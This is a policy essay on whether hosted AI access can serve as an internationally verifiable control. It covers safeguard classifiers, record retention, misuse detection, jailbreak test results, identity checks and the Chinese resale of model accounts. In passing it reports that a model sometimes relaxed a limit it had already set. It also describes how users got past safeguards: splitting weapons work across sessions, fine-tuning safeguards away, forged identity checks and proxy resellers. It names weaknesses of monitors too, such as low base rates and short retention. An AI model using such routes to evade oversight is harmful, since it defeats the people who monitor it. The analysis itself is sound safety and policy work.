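# Hosted access to powerful AI models as a form of control that states could verify

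## Three points at which a powerful AI model can be controlled

Hosted access lets customers use an AI model that stays on its provider's computers. A customer sends text, code or images over a network, and the model processes them in a data centre and returns an answer. ChatGPT works this way. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can read, record or refuse it, and can close the account that sent it.

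That makes hosted access attractive to people who want to limit the misuse of AI, including its use in weapons. It falls between restricting who may possess a model and outlawing particular uses without restricting the models themselves. It is less clear whether governments could rely on hosted access in their dealings with each other, which depends on some technical basics.

### Weights, inference and hosting

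In practice, a trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing units, in which each weight is the strength of a connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or pass it on.

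Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computing than training it, but running a large model is still beyond most private users. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000. Most customers therefore rely on a host, the developer or cloud company that runs the model and answers requests. Customers' software sends these requests to the host through an application programming interface (API).

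Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can stop serving a model, but publishing weights is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing copies that already exist.

Open weights also make fine-tuning easy. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to improve it at one kind of work or change its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can do this without permission, and users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A customer of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the host sells that service.

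### Dual use and the price of adaptation

A general-purpose model has no built-in boundary between civilian and military work. Software that keeps a moving cyclist centered in a camera drone's picture solves much the same problem as software that steers a drone into a moving truck, and a model that has learned to write one has learned most of what it needs to write the other. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes two levels of dual use. People can use an AI system directly for good or bad purposes, and they can modify a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones.

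Modifying a powerful AI model is cheap because the expensive part, training it, is already done. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours (one H100 chip working for one hour) and cost about $490 million. That excludes the experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research computing for 2024 at around $5 billion, of which only about a tenth went into the final runs of released models. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of roughly $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These costs are not directly comparable, because the fine-tuning required an existing model to start from and a stronger one to supply the training examples. But an army that adapts a civilian model also starts with a model that someone else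 has paid to develop.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company EdgeRunner AI adapted gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, by fine-tuning it on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer, so the smaller model had used about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The team compared its adapted model with GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models, on four military tests at three settings each. The adapted model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

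The paper's title claims "Parity with GPT-5", which is a generous reading of the results. The company made the tests itself and keeps them secret. Three of them have fewer than 450 questions, so a tie may only mean that the test was too short to show a difference between the models. The result is still striking for a model that runs on a laptop with no network connection, where no host can see what soldiers ask it.

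### One drone, seen from three places

A government that wants to keep a powerful model out of weapons work can intervene at three points. It can regulate who may store, receive or export the model's weights (weight controls). It can regulate who may send requests to a host and which requests the host may answer. Or it can regulate what people do with the results, through an end-use ban that applies whichever model they used.

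A small team could try to use a civilian coding model to write guidance software for an attack drone. Current models can do at least part of this job. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had several general-purpose models write flight code for a simulated quadcopter. Each flight began about 100 metres up and 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle, with the target marked only in the first camera frame. The code had to follow the vehicle on camera, estimate where it would be next and steer towards it without GPS. The model had twelve launches per trial. After each one it received the flight track and video, much as a human engineer would, and revised its code.

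Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of its launches and a car moving at road speed on 47%. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit them on 15% and 1.6%. Camouflage, evasive driving and decoys made every model fail nearly all the time. The simulation had crude graphics and no real hardware, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the models would perform on a battlefield. But the models had neither internet access nor a human partner, and a real team would have both.

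Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Russia, probably freelancers, who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to build software for a swarm of explosive drones. The software included code for the final steering onto the target and the command to detonate. The three enforcers would have seen very different things.

**The weights.** An enforcer of weight controls watches files, servers and transfers, and would have found nothing in this case. The team needed only the code that Claude wrote, not its weights, so a ban on exporting the weights could have been fully enforced while the guidance software was developed in Russia. If the team had chosen Kimi K3, the enforcer could have noted the day its developer published the weights, and perhaps a download. Everything after that would have happened on the team's own machines.

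**The requests.** As the host, Anthropic saw much more. It linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance programming. It could see that the software had a target category for "person", that the demonstration strikes kept using one fixed coordinate in Donetsk Oblast, and that the group was loading code onto real circuit boards. But its view was incomplete, because the group hid its location behind rented servers and trained its image-recognition model on a machine hired elsewhere. Anthropic also could not confirm the members' claim that they had money from Russia's Ministry of Defence.

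A second case in the same publication, a weapons cell in northern Yemen, shows how a user can deliberately limit what the host sees. The cell hid what its software was for and split the work across many sessions, so that no single session revealed the project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through. Anthropic learned that the cell had test-fired a guided rocket because the engineers came back within hours to ask why it had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, which cut off further answers, but the cell kept the ones it had already received and had by then built a simulation toolkit that runs offline.

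Someone enforcing an end-use ban looks for **the results**, meaning evidence of the weapon itself, such as a test flight, a workshop or wreckage. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally exposed weapons programmes this way, using recovered hardware and public sources. The method works against any drone, even if its makers used no AI. But it tends to expose programmes late, and the flight software in a wrecked drone may carry no trace of the model that helped to write it.

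Some results never become public. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a paper in which researchers from a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then used the summaries to train a domestic model intended to run entirely inside military networks. An enforcer would need access to those networks to check what the model does now.

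Of the three, the host sees the work earliest and in the most detail, provided that it goes through a host. Most of the case for hosted access depends on this advantage.

### Structured access

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, gave the idea of controlling AI at this middle point its name and its theory. AI researchers were debating "publication norms" at the time, meaning which models, code and findings a laboratory should publish. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow, because a model is a tool as well as information that people can copy and inspect, and the owner of a tool can let others use it without giving them the design. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

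He argued that withholding part of the information works badly for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no part of the information enables only the good uses. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute could use it for any purpose.

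Shevlane defines structured access as building "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. If users can retrain a model, they can train its safeguards away, and if they can build their own version, the developer's rules don't bind them. Fine-tuning a model and copying it through its answers therefore threaten the whole scheme, and Shevlane already discussed both.

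Shevlane considered whether a developer could meet these requirements with software that runs on the user's own machine. Engineers had proposed, for instance, encrypting the weights or making a network so sensitive that any change to it ruins its performance. Shevlane called this route "an uphill struggle" and preferred cloud services, which leave the user with no local copy to tamper with. The developer can require a login, treat different customers differently, watch how they use the model and shut out those who break the rules. It can also limit the number of queries, which makes copying the model harder. If it changes its mind about giving access, it can withdraw the model, because it still has the only copy. Shevlane's shorter essay *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this last point with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent they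 are already irreversible.

His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to approved users through an API in 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about uses such as mass-produced disinformation. Hosting then became the normal form of release for the strongest American models. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two closed models that Solaiman and colleagues compared in early 2025, were available only through their developers' services or other hosts. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes keeping weights private as the current practice of America's leading AI companies. In the wider market, however, more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight, by the OECD's count.

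The policy also has a drawback for the American military. GovAI, a research organisation, points out that drone developers can't fine-tune these closed models on military data and face barriers when using them to write military code. The best open-weight alternatives come from China.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run the models. He replied that governments could set the rules for access, or that an independent body could make the decisions. Either way, the developer or someone with authority over it, such as a domestic regulator, does the monitoring.

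A foreign government is in neither position. Outsiders know about the Russian drone group because Anthropic looked through its own records and chose to publish a report. Another state might believe that report, but it has no user accounts or logs of its own to compare it with. Suppose the United States and China made a hosted-access pledge, in which each promised to offer its strongest models only through screened and logged hosting. Each side would know that the other's companies could monitor their customers, but not whether they were doing so, or whether a copy of the same weights was running in a military data centre with no logs. Does a host's ability to monitor use also let another state verify that use?

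## How a host screens, records and stops use

A foreign government could learn no more from a host's records than the host itself knows, which depends on how the host handles and records each request. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a good example because the company has described its safeguards in detail. Anthropic offers the same weights under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current versions.

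### From login to answer

The host first checks that each request comes with a valid login or key. This step, called authentication, shuts out banned accounts and ties each request to a customer, but it doesn't show who is typing. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

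The next step is classifiers, automated filters that look for prohibited subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage check for hacking requests. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, and the two results together determine whether the host blocks the conversation. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI models. The list does not include conventional weapons, so the other steps matter more for a request about drone guidance.

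A classifier can sort requests only by how dangerous they look. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the filter will then usually reach only harmless material.

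Screening also hinders honest customers. Some complained in July that the model would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. The system still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

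If a request passes the classifiers, the model may still refuse it, because Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous tasks. The company tests this with harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the outer filters, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of them, and it refused only 0.03% of innocent prompts on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, reports a lower rate of harmless responses to harmful prompts, 94.67%, also without the outer filters. Under the strict grading, many of the failing answers discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

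The model can assess a conversation as a whole, which helps when the danger builds up over several requests. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and Mythos 5 refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones already amounted to. But it assesses each conversation separately, so it can miss harmful work spread over several. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the September model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

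Classifiers also check the answer as the model writes it. This can catch a dangerous answer to a question that looked harmless. But the answer streams to the user, and the host can't take back what it has already sent. Anthropic charges for the words a user receives before a block.

The filter may also react late in long tasks. In an Anthropic test where the model tries to write attacks on a web browser's code, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average.

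When a classifier flags a request, most versions of Fable 5 pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tell the user. An innocent customer flagged by mistake therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anthropic at first limited help with AI research without telling users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed this within days of the launch, after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage".

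Telling users that a request was rerouted also shows misusers which requests the filter notices. Rerouting, whether or not users are told, makes a hosted model hard to examine from outside. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A foreign government testing the model through a purchased account would have the same difficulty.

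### Thirty days of records

A host can recognise some misuse only by comparing requests over time, because an espionage or extortion campaign may consist of many steps that each look ordinary. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason the company began to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. The company already kept consumers' conversations, so the change affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the host normally discards their prompts and answers. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

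Under a zero-retention agreement, the classifiers still run on every request, the usage policy still applies, and the host can still close the account. Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results, and it can keep text for up to two years if that text is flagged as breaking the policy. The host doesn't keep unflagged text, so it can't search it later for patterns that the classifiers missed.

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the new rule hard to accept, and Anthropic made exceptions to it in less than three months. In September 2026 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of the traffic, but they send warnings to the customer's own staff, and the scheme requires no review by Anthropic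 employees. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal business applications, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this temporary option to Fable 5.2. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

This arrangement suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it is poorly suited to arms control because the warning goes to the customer. If the customer were a defence contractor doing work that its government had promised to prevent, the contractor would receive the warning.

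The records are also spread across several companies. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which sells models from several developers, the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud, and data from Google's equivalent service stays in Google's cloud. Claude is also available on Amazon's cloud through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the data itself. To reconstruct how people had used one model, an investigator would need records from at least three companies and, under the new scheme, from many of their customers.

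Thirty days is also short compared with the length of a weapons project. If a host discovers a group after six months, it may have only the most recent month of the group's unflagged requests.

### Searching across accounts

Hosts have far too much text for people to read, so they use AI models to sort it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that Anthropic uses. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction telling Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a score for how urgently a person should review the conversation.

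On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. The true detection rate could be lower, because comparing the method with another AI system doesn't reveal misuse that both miss. Still, since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other tools had not identified.

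Looking for patterns across many users raises a privacy problem, because customers don't expect the host's staff to browse their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, Anthropic's attempt to solve this problem. Clio uses AI models to strip private details from conversations, group similar ones and describe what each group has in common. Analysts read the descriptions instead of the conversations. Anthropic compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what many people are searching for without showing who they are.

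Safety teams can use Clio to find misuse that nobody thought to look for, including coordinated abuse by several accounts, and to check their filters. According to DeepLearning.AI's *What LLM Users Want*, Clio found large numbers of users who had got past a classifier to produce sexual role-play. It also found groups of conversations that the classifier had flagged wrongly or failed to flag.

Summarising conversations in groups works best for common behaviour. Most of the Russian drone group's work could go unnoticed in such a summary, mixed in with that of other freelance programmers. The summary also does not identify who is responsible, so the host has to go back to particular conversations to act against a customer.

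### One real flag in a thousand

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations that the company retains from its business customers. Approved human reviewers can open those that automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Reviewers can confirm misuse and clear innocent customers, but there are few of them, and prohibited requests may be extremely rare.

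Suppose a host receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are prohibited. Its filter catches 99% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would therefore flag 99 prohibited requests and about 100,000 permitted ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to check them all.

Most flags are false mainly because the offence is so rare, or has a low base rate. If one request in 1,000 were prohibited instead of one in a million, about half of the same filter's flags would be real. A host can therefore monitor common abuse such as fraud much more efficiently than a handful of weapons projects. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues used to test their method, the filter in the example would produce about a million false flags.

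A second filter helps, which is one reason to screen in stages. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 98 real cases and 100 false ones. In practice, both filters tend to wrongly flag the same innocent requests, such as a security engineer's questions about an attack.

How certain a host must be depends on what it will do with a flag. One real case in 1,000 flags may be enough for rerouting, since only one innocent customer in 1,000 gets a weaker answer. It is nowhere near enough for closing accounts, let alone for accusing another country of breaking an agreement.

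Once reviewers are confident, the host can suspend the account, but the user keeps the earlier answers and may come back under another name. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly when it finds significant patterns of misuse. The documents that set out its safeguards contain no such promise to other governments.

### How well the safeguards hold

Developers and outside testers measure safeguards by trying to break them. A successful bypass, or jailbreak, can be narrow, opening up one task, or universal, opening up most of what the safeguards forbid. The two system cards from 2026 report the following results, all from tests concerning hacking.

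| Test | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest with rewards, June | Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow bypasses, none universal |
| Private contest, June | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| UK AI Security Institute, June | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; some steps of longer attacks later |
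| Anthropic's automated attacker, June | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal bypass |
| 10a Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
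| Gray Swan's automated attacker, September | Fable 5.1 | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

The automated attacker gives the clearest comparison, because Anthropic set it the same kind of simple hacking tasks for each model. A drop from 57% to 5% between two models from the same company is a large improvement. The contest results are harder to interpret because participants could not send requests through the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and most of them attacked a similar model instead of Fable 5 itself.

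The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made the fastest progress but had not reliably obtained complete attacks by launch. It warned that its results were provisional and did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examined the safeguards, and according to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

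In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that probably no provider can perfectly resist bypasses today, and that someone will probably find universal bypasses eventually. The company says it doesn't depend on any single barrier. It tries to keep bypasses either narrow or very expensive to develop, and uses monitoring to detect and shut down the ones that succeed. The 30-day records are part of this plan, because researchers need to see how an attack worked before they can block it.

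The reply is reasonable for criminals, who can often find an easier tool, but weaker for states. Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and an intelligence agency could keep a team on the problem for months. The agency would risk exposing its accounts, but that risk depends on the monitoring, which Anthropic has relaxed for some large customers.

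Fixing a bypass can also increase false alarms. After researchers at Amazon reported a bypass in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent requests during routine programming. Fable 5.1 later produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

Unlike tests, records of real misuse show that serious misuse can get past a host's first barriers and that the host can discover it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues summarise two of Anthropic's reports. In 2025 the company disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers, probably backed by a state, used Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. By September 2026 criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were running similar campaigns. Such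 reports can't show how often hosts miss misuse, because they include only what the host found.

### Text and purpose

Even a perfect archive would hold only text, times and account details, so it would not record why someone asked for camera-tracking code or what they did with it.

Hosts therefore judge a user's purpose from clues. Fable 5.1 will search for security flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which users run. The reasoning is that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic admits that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, but the filter blocks them too.

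Two informed readers can also disagree about the same transcript. The US government suspended Fable 5 over the Amazon report, in which the model had found several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic saw the same material as routine defensive work that much weaker models could also do. Both had the evidence and were on good enough terms to settle the matter within three weeks, but two rival states arguing over a log about missile software would start with less trust.

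The problem gets worse when a project consists of many small pieces. Testers of Fable 5.1 found that requests the policy permits individually can add up to a task it forbids. Sometimes the text reveals the purpose, as when the Russian group's software listed "person" as a type of target. But that clue was there because the developers had not removed it, and a military programme that knew its requests were recorded would take more care.

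Hosts make up for some of this by checking who the customer is. Security firms and biomedical researchers approved by Anthropic can get help from Mythos with work that Fable blocks, although the two have identical weights. For these customers, the host considers the account making the request as well as the wording when deciding whether to allow it.

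## Customer identity checks and the resale of accounts

A host that gives some accounts more freedom than others needs to know who is behind each one. Banks do this through know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity, ownership and location before or during service. AI companies are now adopting the same checks. The checks stop careless offenders, but a large resale trade supplies accounts that can pass them.

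### What each check establishes

| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The applicant could receive a message at that number | Whether the number is the applicant's own |
| Payment card and billing address | A bank accepted the cardholder as a customer | Whether the cardholder is the user |
| Network location | Where the last computer to forward the request is | Where the user is |
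| Company ownership | Who holds most of the shares on paper | Control by other means, or through further companies |
| Identity document | A government issued papers in that name | Whether the person showing them is that person |
| Live selfie | The person on the document took part in the check | Who uses the account afterwards |

The last row matters most for resale because a selfie ties an account to a real person on one day, but the account may then send requests for a year.

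### How Anthropic tightened its rules

Anthropic is the best case to follow because its regional blocking is, according to Zilan Qian's May 2026 study *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, the most rigorous of any company's. Anthropic offers Claude only in listed countries, which exclude Russia, mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. A new customer needs a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a billing address that matches the card.

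A Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic closed that route, at least on paper, in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled by owners from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that such companies may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), no major American AI company had publicly made such a move before, and it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

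To apply the rule, the host has to investigate who owns a customer. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software maker in Malaysia. The Chinese firm's share of the software maker's profits is only 36%, but it has enough votes to control both companies. The Malaysian company's papers may list only the Singaporean owner, so the host has to find out for itself who owns the holding company.

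In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to prove who they were. TechRadar quotes the company as saying that a verification prompt may appear when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, or during routine checks. Anthropic asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform.

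Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect in July provided for identity checks on consumer plans but not on business subscriptions, according to Techzine. The company's verification page now covers organisations too. They must give a legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying must show ID.

In November, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) showed that this rule was already in force. It excludes people in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees elsewhere, and companies in which owners from such a region hold a controlling stake.

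A passport can't settle most of these points. A Russian emigrant in Berlin who works for a German firm is eligible, while a Canadian living in Beijing is not. Passports may still affect the outcome, though. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints of bans from people who had shown Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that one Chinese passport holder passed a review on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others kept theirs. These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for the bans. By 12 November it had published no totals for checks or closures, so outsiders can't work out how often it shuts out an eligible customer or lets in a barred one.

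### Vetted access

Identity checks can also decide how much of a model's ability a customer gets. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is one such vetted-access programme. OpenAI has another, called Trusted Access for Cyber. As ice-ice-bear (2026), a blog that summarises company announcements, describes it, the programme had three levels in May 2026:

- GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, for everyone
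- GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for verified defenders who analyse malware or check software fixes
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, for people with authorisation to attack a system in order to test it

A host can vet a few hundred security firms by telephoning them, reading their contracts and asking what they intend to do, but it can't investigate millions of subscribers. Vetting also lets it be stricter with everyone else, because people with a good reason to do dangerous work can apply for vetted access. Anthropic's closest partners are even easier to identify. When the company announced Fable 5's return in July, it named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in Project Glasswing, with whom it was proposing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

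But an approved organisation may contain thousands of people. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for connections to the models. An employee can use a model through such a tool without an Anthropic account, so the company, rather than the host, decides who gets to use it.

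Vetted accounts are more valuable to a thief or a spy than ordinary ones, but Qian, who documents a busy trade in ordinary Claude access, gives no example of anyone selling access to Mythos. If vetted accounts stay out of that trade, vetting limits access to the most dangerous abilities even when resellers can supply everything else.

### Transfer stations

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied what Chinese developers call transfer stations (中转站), which are servers outside China that sit between a customer and the host. The customer sends the station a request and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The station forwards the request through one of its own accounts and passes back the answer, so the host sees the station's account and location. Legitimate services such as OpenRouter also forward requests, but under open agreements with the models' developers.

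The trade has three layers. The top layer consists of suppliers, including merchants with large stocks of accounts, sellers of phone verification and payment brokers. Some use forged documents to get through identity checks, and others recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. The stations in the middle take the money, spread the traffic across their accounts and replace accounts as the host closes them. The bottom layer consists of programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers who buy in bulk. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly.

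Stations charge far less than the official price. A station typically charges one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for use that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Qian reports a usual discount of 70–90%, with some offers at 10% or even 5% of the official rate. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary from October, puts the prices of stations using pooled accounts at 5–30% of the official ones.

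Stations fund these discounts partly by collecting free trial credits, unused allowances and student discounts. They also split subscriptions between customers, because Anthropic's $200 monthly plan allows far more use than $200 would buy at metered prices. Some accounts run on stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many. A station can also save money by secretly passing requests to a cheaper model, or earn more by selling its customers' requests and the answers as training data for other models. Developers told Qian that the real profit comes from this data, but she could not confirm that operators sell it systematically.

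Part of the discount therefore comes from the gap between Anthropic's subscription and metered prices. Narrowing that gap would hurt the stations' business without any identity checks, but it would also annoy heavy users who follow the rules.

Qian worked from public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, which are good evidence of how the trade is organised but not of its size. Other evidence suggests that it is large. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing, who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar models. Huxiu reports that the intermediary b.ai passed two million users less than six months after the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun (孙宇晨) launched it. Demand also looks durable. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s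 Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers at several Chinese technology companies said that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

Large companies may have their own ways around the restrictions. According to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that firms including Ant, the Chinese payments group, had been using Claude through workarounds. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also names ByteDance, and lists overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure among the alleged routes. If the reports are right, the ownership rule had not stopped the kind of company it was written for. When a company buys access through a cloud service, Anthropic also depends on the cloud provider to know who the customer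 is.

### What the buyers get

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), mostly from the CISPA research centre in Germany, tested whether such services deliver the models they advertise. Their paper, *Real Money, Fake Models*, calls the services shadow APIs. The researchers first looked at papers from two AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which had used at least one shadow API. They then traced the addresses of those shadow APIs to other projects and identified 17 services that had supplied results for 187 papers.

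Qian describes the study as an audit of 17 proxies, but the researchers tested only three of them in depth. Between September and December 2025, they sent the same questions to eight models through each service and through the official APIs. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and did not include Claude, so the results are only indirect evidence about the trade in Claude access.

In the most quoted result, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, correctly answered 83.82% of questions from American medical licensing exams through the official API and about 37.00% through the proxies. The team also used a test called fingerprinting, sending each service a set of chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. The answers from all three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that the proxies had not substituted a cheaper model. The researchers suspect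 that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

Substitution better explains other results. Of the 24 combinations of model and service, 11 failed the fingerprint test. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. In trials on models whose identity was known, the test wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 combinations would be expected to fail by chance, so most of the 11 failures are probably real. Higher prices did not predict better answers.

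The drawbacks of buying access through a proxy are mildly good news for a host worried about weapons work. A customer who wants a frontier model may get a much weaker one, or a strong one with its reasoning cut short. The proxy's operator can also keep a copy of every request and sell it. A military laboratory with secrets would be foolish to use such a seller, but it could run its own proxy. Qian reports that some Chinese developers already do this to protect their privacy.

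### Why bans leave the supply intact

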